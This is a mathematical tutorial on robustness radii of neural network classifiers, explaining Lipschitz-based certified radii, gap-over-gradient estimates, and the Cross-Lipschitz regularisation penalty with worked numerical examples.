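# Estimated and guaranteed robustness radii from Lipschitz constants

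## What a robustness radius is and what can be known about it

The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest input that receives a different label. The radius matters because neural networks often change their answer after a very small change to the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, traces the systematic study of this problem to two groups that worked independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an altered input that looks like the original but is misclassified.

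The robustness radius is easy to define but very hard to compute for networks of useful size. A common shortcut is to take the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score, and divide it by the maximum rate at which that gap can shrink as the input changes. The result is a guarantee if the rate used is a proven upper bound, and only an estimate if the rate is itself estimated.

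### Logits and the distance to another label

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Most networks then apply the softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. This preserves their order, so it never changes the prediction. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 7, 5 and 6. The prediction is cat, with a logit gap of 2 over dog and 1 over fox.

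The logit of class j at input x is f_j(x), and c is the class predicted at the original input. For each rival class j, the margin function is g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction remains c as long as g_j(x) is positive for every rival.

An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ that, added to an input x, changes the prediction. Its size depends on the choice of norm. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute coordinates, each raised to the power p, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute coordinate. For example, δ = (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.7 in the 1-norm, 0.5 in the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length) and 0.4 in the ∞-norm. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the smallest adversarial perturbation in the ∞-norm tends to change every feature a little, while the smallest in the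 1-norm changes few features, sometimes only one.

With a norm fixed, the robustness radius is

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ for which g_j(x + δ) ≤ 0 for some rival j.

A tie between two classes counts here as a change of label. Hein and Andriushchenko also require x + δ to be a legal input, such as an image whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Dropping this requirement gives an adversary more perturbations to choose from, so the radius can shrink but not grow. Any distance that is safe without the requirement is therefore also safe with it.

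A large radius is evidence that a network's prediction is stable near x, but not that the prediction is correct. A network that confidently mislabels x will also mislabel every input within the radius.

### Slopes, dual norms and Lipschitz constants

The gradient of a function lists its rate of change along each coordinate. For example, h(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has gradient (3, 4) everywhere. If the input moves by at most 0.1, how far h can fall depends on the norm used to measure the move. Under the 2-norm, h can fall by 0.5, by moving directly against the gradient. Under the ∞-norm, both coordinates can decrease by 0.1, so h can fall by 0.7. Under the 1-norm, h falls most when only x₂ decreases, by 0.4.

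The multipliers 5, 7 and 4 are the 2-norm, the 1-norm and the ∞-norm of the gradient. In general, by Hölder's inequality, when we measure input changes in the p-norm, we measure gradients in its dual norm, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and the ∞-norm are dual to each other.

The slope of a nonlinear function varies from place to place. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ₚ for all inputs x and y. For a differentiable function, it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs. The function sin(3x) has Lipschitz constant 3, although its slope at the top of each wave is 0. The function x² has no finite global constant, because it gets steeper without limit, but within distance 1 of the origin its local Lipschitz constant is 2. Hein and Andriushchenko use the term cross-Lipschitz constant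 for the Lipschitz constant of a margin function, the difference of two logits.

### The linear classifier, where division gives the exact answer

For a classifier with linear logits, the distance to a rival is the logit gap divided by the dual norm of the margin function's gradient, and the radius is the smallest of these distances over all rivals. The cat, dog and fox scores above could come from such a model, with two input features and the logits

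- cat: 3x₁ + 4x₂
- dog: 5, whatever the input
- fox: 2x₁ + 4x₂

At x = (1, 1) the scores are 7 for cat, 5 for dog and 6 for fox. The margin of cat over dog has gradient (3, 4), so in the 2-norm the distance to dog is 2/5 = 0.4. The margin of cat over fox has gradient (1, 0), so the distance to fox is 1/1 = 1. The radius is therefore 0.4, and dog is the nearest other class, even though fox scores higher than dog. At (0.76, 0.68), a distance of 0.4 from x, cat's score drops to 5 and ties with dog's. The radius is 2/7, about 0.286, in the ∞-norm and 0.5 in the 1-norm.

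Division is exact here because the margin shrinks at the same rate everywhere and some direction achieves the full rate that the dual norm allows. In a neural network, some direction still achieves the full rate at each point where the gradient exists, but that rate is not the same everywhere.

### A small network with a known radius

One tiny network will serve as the test case for every method that follows. Its building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, u): it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The network has one input and three ReLU units, with input weights 1, −1 and 1, biases 0, 0 and −0.5, output weights −0.2, 0.2 and −2, and an output bias of 1. Its output is the margin of the predicted class over a single rival:

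g(x) = 1 − 0.2 max(0, x) + 0.2 max(0, −x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5).

Since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is just x, this simplifies to

g(x) = 1 − 0.2x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5).

The input under study is x = 0, where the logit gap is g(0) = 1. The gap only grows to the left of 0, so any change of label must lie to the right. Between 0 and 0.5 the third unit is off and the gap falls by 0.2 per unit of input, reaching 0.9 at x = 0.5. The third unit then switches on and the slope becomes −2.2, so the gap reaches zero after a further 0.9/2.2 = 0.409, at x = 0.909. The input is one-dimensional, so every p-norm is the absolute value and the true robustness radius is 0.909 in all of them.

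### Why the same walk fails on a large network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so in principle one could solve a linear problem on every piece and keep the nearest change of label. In practice there can be far too many pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions for a network with ℓ layers, at most n units in each hidden layer and d inputs. For two hidden layers of 100 units and ten inputs, that is about 10⁴⁰ regions.

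There is probably no fast way to compute the robustness radius of every ReLU classifier. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) builds on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues to prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. Checking a proposed example is quick, but a fast method for finding one in all cases would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The complementary problem, proving that no example exists, is coNP-complete. Approximating the radius can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the radius in the 1-norm, where n is the number of neurons. For ten thousand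 neurons, that factor is about 9.

Dividing by the exact steepest slope is not a general solution either. Froese and colleagues show that computing a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that even approximating it is NP-hard with two. Limiting the number of inputs does not avoid the problem in general, because under a standard complexity assumption no algorithm does essentially better than enumerating the regions.

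These are worst-case theorems, and their proofs use networks built to be hard. Exact radii have been somewhat easier to compute for trained networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported them for a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The method starts with an interval known to contain the radius, from 0 to the size of an attack's perturbation, and narrows it by repeatedly using a verifier to check whether the label can change within some intermediate distance. Marro and Lombardi went further with a solver that searches directly for the nearest adversarial example. They ran it on about 2,300 test images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), for networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The project took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver still failed to determine the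 exact radius for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), shows how far exact methods currently reach. One benchmark in this year's contest uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Its proposer ran 60,000 queries on α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest, to check whether the label can change within a fixed distance. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the verifier left 2,994 unresolved, including 14% of those for one network. That is real progress since 2017. But each query covers only one distance, and narrowing down the radius by a factor of a thousand through bisection takes ten queries. Networks with ordinary training are usually harder to verify than these.

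### Attack distortions, certified radii and estimates

When the radius cannot be computed, three kinds of number are used in its place. The table gives an example of each for the small network at x = 0, where the true radius is 0.909.

| Number | Relation to the radius | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack distortion | Never smaller | 1.2, from an attack that tried x = 1.2 and found g = −0.64 |
| Certified radius | Never larger | 0.455, the gap of 1 divided by the steepest slope, 2.2 |
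| Estimate | Either side | 5, the gap of 1 divided by the slope at x = 0, 0.2 |

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a label-changing perturbation, and its distortion is the size of the one it found. Because that perturbation exists, the radius cannot be larger than the distortion, but it could be smaller by an unknown amount. On the small networks where Marro and Lombardi knew the exact radius, the best result from a pool of seven attacks exceeded it by only 4.1% on average for MNIST and 2.2% for CIFAR-10. That is good evidence that strong attacks get close to the radius on networks of that size. On a network too large for an exact solver, nobody can check the overshoot this way, and a failed attack does not prove that no label-changing perturbation exists.

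A certified radius comes with a proof that no smaller perturbation changes the label. A method is sound if its certified radius never exceeds the true one. A sound method can still be useless, since a certified radius of 0 is always correct, so it also matters whether the bound is tight (close to the true radius) or loose (far below it). Over a test set, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius reaches a given size. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the VNN-COMP benchmark labels 83.5% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at distance 2/255, where 1/255 is the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The verifier ran out of time on a further 6.6%, so the share of images that are both correctly labeled and truly robust at that distance is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

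Estimates are the easiest of the three to misread, because the slope is in the denominator of the radius, so an error in the slope moves the radius in the opposite direction. Overestimating the slope makes the quotient too small, which is safe, but underestimating it may make the quotient too large. A lower bound on the radius therefore requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, as the next section proves. Measuring slopes at actual inputs gives only a lower bound on the constant, because even with a million inputs, the steepest measured slope may be below the true maximum.

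*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes its widely used score as an estimator of a lower bound on the radius. Such an estimate can be larger than the radius, although the wording makes it easy to mistake for a true lower bound. In the small network, the slope has size 0.2 everywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so the quotient is 5 for any slope measured there. But at x = 1, a fifth of that distance away, the margin is already −0.2 and the label has changed.

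## The theorem that turns a logit gap into a guaranteed radius

Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017 that dividing the logit gap by an upper bound on its slope gives a certified radius. The bound needs to hold only within a ball around the input.

### The statement

Let B(x, R) be the ball of all inputs within distance R of x in the p-norm. For each rival class j, let L_j(R) be the largest dual norm that the gradient of the margin function g_j reaches anywhere in that ball. This is the local cross-Lipschitz constant. The theorem assumes that every logit is continuously differentiable, which means that its gradient exists everywhere and never jumps. Under that assumption, no perturbation smaller than

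α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / L_j(R) }

changes the predicted class.

For a given R, the formula divides each rival class's logit gap by its Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius R, then takes the smaller of R and the smallest quotient. Every R gives a valid certified radius, though a poor choice gives a smaller one, and the outer maximum selects the largest.

Hein and Andriushchenko's original wording also covers perturbations of size exactly α. At that size the margin can be zero, and since a tie counts here as a change of label, the guarantee holds only for perturbations strictly smaller than α. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan's survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the strict inequality.

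### The proof

Take one rival j and one perturbation δ, and walk in a straight line from x to x + δ. The variable t, running from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the walk completed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the margin at the end is the margin at the start plus all the changes along the way:

g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results.

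Now suppose that δ changes the label to j. Then g_j(x + δ) is zero or negative, so the integral must have cancelled the whole gap. Hölder's inequality limits how fast this can happen, because the inner product of two vectors is never larger in size than the p-norm of one times the q-norm of the other. Therefore

g_j(x) ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ∫₀¹ ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖_q dt.

The integral is now the average slope along the walk, measured in the dual norm. In the small network, the slope is 0.2 for the first 0.5 of the walk from 0 to the label change at 0.909, and 2.2 for the remaining 0.409. The average is 1.1, and 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, the distance to the label change. If we knew the average slope on the way to the nearest label change, we could compute the radius exactly.

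We don't know this average because we don't know where the nearest label change is, so we replace it with the maximum over the ball, L_j(R). If a label-changing perturbation δ has ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ R, the whole walk stays inside the ball, and the bound ‖δ‖ₚ ≥ g_j(x) / L_j(R) holds. Otherwise, ‖δ‖ₚ > R. In both cases, ‖δ‖ₚ is at least the smaller of R and g_j(x) / L_j(R).

An adversary can target any other class j, so the certified radius is the smallest of these numbers over all j. The argument holds separately for every R, so we can take the largest radius it gives.

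Weng and colleagues give a shorter proof that uses neither the integral nor Hölder's inequality. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin function g, then by definition g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖ₚ, and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ₚ is below g(x)/L. For a function of one variable, the graph of g must stay in the double cone between the lines through (x, g(x)) with slopes L and −L, so it cannot reach zero before the cone does. In the small network, the cone with slope 2.2 reaches zero at 0.4545, where the margin is still 0.909.

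In this version, L can come from the gradient or any other method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, states the result in the same general form, for any norm and with a separate constant for each rival class.

### The cap and the choice of R

The theorem is false without the cap at R. The table applies the formula to the small network at x = 0, where the gap is 1 and the true radius is 0.909.

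| R | Steepest slope in the ball | Gap divided by slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4545 | 0.4545 |
| No limit | 2.2 | 0.4545 | 0.4545 |

In the first two rows, the quotient of 5 uses a slope checked only up to R, so the certified radius cannot exceed R. The last row uses the global constant, which gives a certified radius of 0.4545. The best local choice, R = 0.5, raises it to 0.5 because it stops just short of the steep part.

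As R grows, L_j(R) never decreases, so the quotient never increases. The best R is where the rising line R meets the falling quotient, and a bisection search can find it. In the small network they never meet, because the quotient drops from 5 to 0.4545 at R = 0.5, so the best value is at the drop. To certify accuracy at only one distance ε, it is enough to set R = ε and check whether every gap exceeds ε times L_j(ε). For the small network at ε = 0.6, the product is 1.32, which exceeds the gap, so the check fails even though the label is safe there.

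Hein and Andriushchenko argue for local constants because an ideal robust classifier is almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, so a global constant describes only the transitions. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. The cap limits the benefit, though. If the classifier is flat within distance w of an input and very steep just beyond, the certified radius is about w, however large the gap.

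Restricting the inputs can increase the guaranteed radius further. Hein and Andriushchenko note that if only images with pixel values between 0 and 1 count, the maximum need only cover the part of the ball that contains such images. The proof still works because the set of these images is convex, so the straight line between any two of them stays within the set.

### Networks with kinks

Most networks violate the theorem's assumption because they use ReLUs, and a ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Hein and Andriushchenko avoided the problem in their experiments by using softplus, a smooth function that can be made as close to a ReLU as desired.

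The proof has to account for kinks, even though they take up no volume and a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one. It integrates the gradient along a straight line, and that line can run along a kink for its whole length. For example, if x₁ stays at 0 while x₂ increases, the gradient of max(0, x₁) + x₂ does not exist at any point on the line, so there is nothing to integrate.

Weng and colleagues solve this with the one-sided directional derivative, the rate at which the function changes as one starts to move from a point in a given direction. This derivative always exists for a ReLU network, and in the example above it equals 1 along the whole walk. Their lemma replaces the largest gradient norm with the largest such rate over all points in the ball and all directions of unit length in the p-norm.

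The proof restricts the network to the straight line between two inputs, which makes it a function of one variable. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs belongs to a convex region of the input space, so the line passes through each region at most once. There are finitely many patterns, so the function has finitely many kinks along the line. Between two kinks the function is linear and changes by at most L times the length of the piece. The lengths of the pieces add up to the distance between the inputs, so the total change is at most L times that distance. This is the Lipschitz inequality, from which the short proof above derives the guaranteed radius.

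Another way to handle kinks is to use the Clarke gradient, which at a kink is the set of all limits of nearby gradients and everything between them. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) derives the interval from 0 to 1 for a ReLU at zero. One then takes the largest dual norm of any member of these sets across the ball.

The small network shows two things to watch for. Its steep part starts exactly at 0.5, where the Clarke gradient runs from −2.2 to −0.2. A strict reading therefore assigns the slope 2.2 to the closed ball with R = 0.5. Every smaller R still gets 0.2, so the certified radius comes as close to 0.5 as one likes. (The Lipschitz constant between points inside the closed ball is also 0.2, which gives 0.5 directly.)

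The other problem is at x = 0, where the first two ReLUs both have their kinks. Together they compute −0.2x, so the true slope is −0.2. But if each unit's slope may independently be anything from 0 to 1, the combined slope may be anything from −0.4 to 0. That range is safe to use because it contains the true slope, though its steepest value is twice as steep as necessary. Choosing a single slope for each unit is not safe. Software usually sets a ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so the computed gradient at x = 0 is 0, which would make the quotient infinite.

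### What happens when a condition fails

The theorem depends more on continuity than on smoothness. Suppose a preprocessing step rounds each pixel to one of 16 values before the network sees it. The output is then constant between rounding thresholds and can jump at them. The gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the formula certifies any distance, even though a tiny change that pushes a pixel across a threshold may change the label. Such a classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, and its zero gradients are not evidence of robustness.

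Some continuous networks have no finite global constant either. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. The global certificate for such a layer is a radius of zero, which is valid but useless. A local constant can still be finite, because a finite ball contains no arbitrarily large inputs. Layer normalisation, another standard component of transformers, can be a problem even locally, because it divides by the spread of a token's values and its slope diverges as that spread approaches zero.

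Dividing by the wrong norm of the gradient can overstate the radius. Against perturbations in the ∞-norm, using the gradient's 2-norm instead of its 1-norm would give the linear classifier a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.286. With d input features, the 1-norm can be up to √d times the 2-norm, or about 55 times for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Against perturbations in the 1-norm, dividing by the 2-norm would not overstate the radius, because the correct denominator is the ∞-norm, which is never larger than the 2-norm.

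Checking only the class with the second-highest score is also unsafe, because another class may be nearer, as in the linear classifier. A certificate must account for every other class unless one Lipschitz constant holds for all the margin functions.

### Three denominators

The pairwise form of the theorem needs a constant for every pair of classes, which means 45 constants for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give two forms for the 2-norm that each need only one Lipschitz constant.

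The first treats the whole list of logits as a single output. Let L be a number such that the list changes by at most L times the size of the input change, with both changes measured in the 2-norm. The certified radius is then

(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 L).

The √2 comes from the worst-case change in the logits. If the logit vector moves a Euclidean distance s, the gap shrinks most when the predicted class's logit falls by s/√2 and the rival's logit rises by s/√2, which reduces the gap by √2 s. Since L covers all the logits together, the same bound applies to every rival, so only the runner-up needs checking.

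The factor changes in other norms, and Luo and colleagues derive it from Hölder's inequality. A logit gap is the inner product of the logits with a vector that has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. The q-norm of that vector, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, is 2 to the power 1/q. The factor is therefore 1 for the 1-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm. L must be a Lipschitz constant for the same p-norm on inputs and logits.

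*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that the factor of √2 is the best possible without knowing more about the network. For example, two logits with slopes 1 and −1 have a joint Lipschitz constant of √2, so the denominator is √2 × √2 = 2, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks.

The whole-network radius is much too small when the logits move together. Take a network with one input x and the logits 1 + x and 0.9x. The margin function is 1 + 0.1x, so at x = 0 the gap is 1, the slope is 0.1, and the pairwise radius is 1/0.1 = 10. This is also the true radius, since the logits tie at x = −10. The joint constant L of the two logits is √(1² + 0.9²), about 1.345, so the whole-network radius is 1/(1.414 × 1.345), or about 0.53. It is 19 times too small because L includes the movement the two logits share, which doesn't affect the label.

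The whole-network radius can be smaller than the pairwise radius by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, adding 100x to both logits leaves the label and softmax probabilities unchanged at every input and keeps the pairwise radius at 10, but reduces the whole-network radius to about 0.005.

Even so, the whole-network form is convenient when the network's constant is known in advance. If a network is built so that L = 1, the certified radius is the gap divided by √2, and Brau and colleagues emphasise that computing it takes only one forward pass. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that the calculation should use the logits, not the softmax probabilities. According to Luo and colleagues, the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in the 2-norm, so using probabilities could halve the denominator, but the gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1. For a logit gap of 10, the logits give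 a radius of about 7.1/L, while the probabilities give at most 1.4/L.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' other form treats the last layer separately. In most networks, this layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a bias. Let w_j be the list of weights for class j, and let L_sub be a Lipschitz constant for everything before the last layer. The margin function over j then changes at a rate of at most ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ L_sub, which replaces L_j. This form requires one constant that is hard to compute and a few subtractions, which cancel any change the last layer makes equally to both logits.

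How well this works depends on how the network is written. If the two-logit example feeds x directly into a last layer with weights 1 and 0.9, then L_sub is 1, the weights differ by 0.1, and the radius is 10. If an earlier layer already computes x and 0.9x and the last layer only copies them and adds the bias, the weight lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their difference has norm √2, L_sub is 1.345, and the radius is 0.53 again. The function is the same in both cases, but in the second the logits' shared movement arises before the last layer, so subtracting the last layer's weights doesn't cancel it.

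The small network shows the same dependence. Its output weights, −0.2, 0.2 and −2, serve as w_c − w_j and have norm 2.02. At most two of its ReLUs are active at once, so L_sub is √2, and the last-layer radius is 1/(2.02 × 1.414), about 0.35. The whole-network form also depends on the two logits whose difference is the margin g. If they are g and 0, the constant L is 2.2 and the radius is 0.32. If they are g/2 and −g/2, L is 1.1 × √2 and the radius is 0.4545, the same as in the pairwise form.

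| Denominator | Constants required | Two logits, true radius 10 | Small network, true radius 0.909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, L_j | One for each pair of classes | 10 | 0.4545 |
| Whole network, √2 L | One | 0.53 | 0.32 or 0.4545 |
| Last layer, ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ L_sub | One, plus the last layer's weights | 10 or 0.53 | 0.35 |

All the radii in the table use exact global constants. Exact constants are impractical to compute for a large network, so the usual substitute is an upper bound that multiplies one constant per layer. With such a bound, the last-layer form never gives a smaller radius than the whole-network form, because the whole-network product includes the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch any vector, and √2 times that factor is at least ‖w_c − w_j‖₂. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore used the last-layer form to calculate certified radii in their experiments.

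## Dividing the gap by the gradient at one point, and the Cross-Lipschitz penalty

Bounding the slope of a margin function over a whole ball is hard, but the function's gradient at the input is easy to compute because neural network training software already computes gradients. Dividing the logit gap by the dual norm of this gradient gives the gap-over-gradient estimate, which resembles a certified radius but is not proven to be one.

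### A radius from one gradient

Near x, a differentiable margin function is almost linear in the perturbation δ:

g_j(x + δ) ≈ g_j(x) + ⟨∇g_j(x), δ⟩.

By Hölder's inequality, the inner product is never below −‖∇g_j(x)‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, and some direction reaches that value. If the approximation held exactly, the margin over class j would first reach zero at the distance

g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖_q,

and the smallest of these quotients over all rivals would be the robustness radius. For a linear classifier the approximation does hold exactly, which is why division gave the true radius in the cat, dog and fox example. For any other classifier, the quotient is the distance at which the label would change if the slope stayed as it is at x.

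In the small network, the quotient at x = 0 is 5, but the true radius is 0.909, because the margin falls 11 times as fast once the third unit switches on.

A second network errs in the opposite direction. Its margin function is

g(x) = 1 − 2x + 1.9 max(0, x − 0.25).

At x = 0 the gap is 1 and the slope has size 2, so the estimated radius is 0.5. But the ReLU switches on at x = 0.25 and reduces the size of the slope to 0.1. At x = 0.5, where the label should change according to the estimate, the gap is still 0.475. It reaches zero only at x = 5.25, more than ten times as far away.

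The estimate can therefore be larger or smaller than the true radius, depending on how the margin function bends. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so when every margin function is convex, as in the second network, the estimate is a lower bound on the radius. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so a concave margin function, as in the small network, reaches zero at or before the estimated distance. The margin functions of larger networks usually bend both ways, and the gradient at one point is not enough to tell which bend comes first.

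A limit on the bending would turn the estimate into a guarantee. Suppose that, in the 2-norm, the gradient of g changes by at most M per unit of distance, and let s be its norm at x. Then a perturbation of size r leaves the margin at no less than g(x) − sr − Mr²/2, which is positive for every r below

(√(s² + 2M g(x)) − s) / M.

A ReLU network has no finite M because its slopes jump. If we replace each ReLU in the small network with the smooth softplus function ln(1 + e^(10u))/10, M is at most 5. The gap-over-gradient estimate is then 4.7, the true radius is 0.908, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.59. The certificate requires a proven upper bound on M, just as a Lipschitz certificate requires one on the Lipschitz constant.

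### Uses that tolerate the error

A researcher can use the estimate to quickly pick out the inputs or rival classes that seem most worth checking with a slow, exact method, since estimating the distance to every rival takes only a forward pass and one backward pass per logit. The resulting order can be wrong. For the two networks above, the estimates are 5 and 0.5 but the true radii are 0.909 and 5.25, so the estimates wrongly rank the first network as more robust.

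An attack can use the same linear approximation to choose its first step, and a wrong step does little harm because the attack can check whether the label changed. Hein and Andriushchenko built such an attack for images. For each rival class, it finds the smallest perturbation that closes the gap in the linear approximation while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They solve this exactly, in time proportional to d log d for d pixels, whereas earlier attacks ignored the pixel limits and clipped the result afterwards.

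Clipping a step to the valid pixel range can give a different result from including that range in the optimization. Suppose a linear margin function has gradient (3, 4) and a gap of 2 at x = (1, 0.1). The shortest unrestricted step is (−0.24, −0.32), but the second pixel can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches 0. Clipping the step leaves a gap of 0.88, so the label does not change. The exact solution lowers the second pixel by 0.1 and the first by 0.533, which closes the gap at a distance of 0.543.

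Real networks are not linear, so the attack then replaces the gap in the linear problem with a free number and adjusts it by bisection until the perturbed input lies on the boundary between two labels. In the small network, this shortens the first step from 5 to 0.909, the true radius. With many input features, the direction of the step also comes from the approximation, so the attack may reach the boundary at a point that isn't the nearest one.

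The estimate is also differentiable almost everywhere in the network's weights, so training can increase it. Elsayed and colleagues built a margin loss on this ratio in 2018. Hein and Andriushchenko penalised the slopes and relied on the ordinary loss to widen the gaps.

### The Cross-Lipschitz penalty

The certified radius is large when the logit gaps are large and the margin functions are flat throughout the ball. Ordinary training already enlarges the gaps, because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct class. Hein and Andriushchenko added a term for the slopes, the Cross-Lipschitz regularisation functional:

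Ω(f) = (1 / (nK²)) Σᵢ Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖₂².

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, K is the number of classes, and l and m each run over all the classes. Training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λΩ(f), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the linear classifier with logits for cat, dog and fox, the three gradients are (3, 4), (0, 0) and (2, 4). The squared norms of their differences are 25 for cat and dog, 1 for cat and fox, and 20 for dog and fox. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so Ω = 2 × 46 / 9, about 10.2. The dog–fox pair contributes about 4.4 of this, although it does not affect the radius of an input that the classifier labels cat.

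The double sum over classes equals 2K times the sum of the squared distances between each logit's gradient and the average of all K gradients. Evaluating Ω therefore takes K gradients per input and no pairwise comparisons. Adding the same function to every logit leaves Ω unchanged, because it shifts every gradient and their average by the same amount. The cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, since it depends only on differences between logits.

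A penalty on each logit's own slope lacks this property. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, for example, penalises the Jacobian, the table of the slopes of every output with respect to every input feature. The squared size of the logits' Jacobian is the sum of the squared distances of the logit gradients from their average, plus K times the squared norm of that average. For the logits 1 + x and 0.9x, the total is 1.81, of which 1.805 comes from the average slope. Ω is only 0.005 for these logits, and it stays at 0.005 if we add 100x to both.

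### Kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer

For two kinds of classifier the gradients have simple formulas, so Ω does too. A kernel method scores an input by its similarity to the training inputs. Its logits are f_j(x) = Σ_r α_jr k(x_r, x), where k measures similarity and training sets the coefficients α. Substituting the gradients into the definition gives

Ω(f) = (1 / (nK²)) Σᵢ Σ_{l,m} Σ_{r,s} (α_lr − α_mr)(α_ls − α_ms) ⟨∇k(x_r, xᵢ), ∇k(x_s, xᵢ)⟩,

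with the gradients of k taken in its second argument. This is a sum of squared lengths of vectors that are linear in α, so it is convex, like the cross-entropy loss. Any minimum that an optimiser finds is therefore a global one, which is never assured for a neural network.

For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the logits are f_j(x) = Σ_r w_jr σ(⟨u_r, x⟩), where u_r holds the input weights of hidden unit r, w_jr its output weight for class j, and σ is the activation function. The penalty becomes

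Ω(f) = (2 / (nK²)) Σ_{r,s} (K Σ_l w_lr w_ls − Σ_l w_lr Σ_m w_ms) ⟨u_r, u_s⟩ Σᵢ σ′(⟨u_r, xᵢ⟩) σ′(⟨u_s, xᵢ⟩).

The formula printed in the 2017 paper is missing a factor of K before the first sum over classes. A network whose output weights are the same for every class shows that the factor is needed. Its logits are all equal, so the penalty must be zero, but the formula without K gives a negative value.

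Deeper networks have no such short formula, but automatic differentiation can compute Ω for them. This is slow because each of the K logits needs its own gradient, and training must then differentiate the result again. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, it made training 32-layer residual networks ten times slower. Penalising the gradient of a single number, such as the loss, takes much less computation. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients (2018)* reports that such a method adds one backward pass.

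### A small penalty certifies nothing

Ω measures slopes only at the training points, but the theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in a ball. Ω also averages over points and pairs, so it can be small even when a few margins are steep. The table shows three margin functions for a two-class network with logits g and 0 and a single training input at x = 0. Here Ω is half the squared slope of g at 0.

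| Margin function | Ω | Estimate | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 0.2x | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 − 0.2x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) | 0.02 | 5 | 0.909 |
| 1 − 2x + 1.9 max(0, x − 0.25) | 2 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

The first two functions have the same penalty, but one's radius is more than five times the other's. The third has 100 times their penalty and the largest radius. If the training inputs were spread along the whole line, Ω would include the steep part of the second function, so the penalty is more informative where the data are dense. With thousands of pixel dimensions, most of the ball around a training image contains no other training image.

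Comparing Ω between networks can also mislead because Ω depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by 10 divides Ω by 100, but it divides each gap and its slope by 10, so every label and radius stays the same. During training, the cross-entropy loss discourages this scaling because it rises when the gaps on correctly classified inputs shrink.

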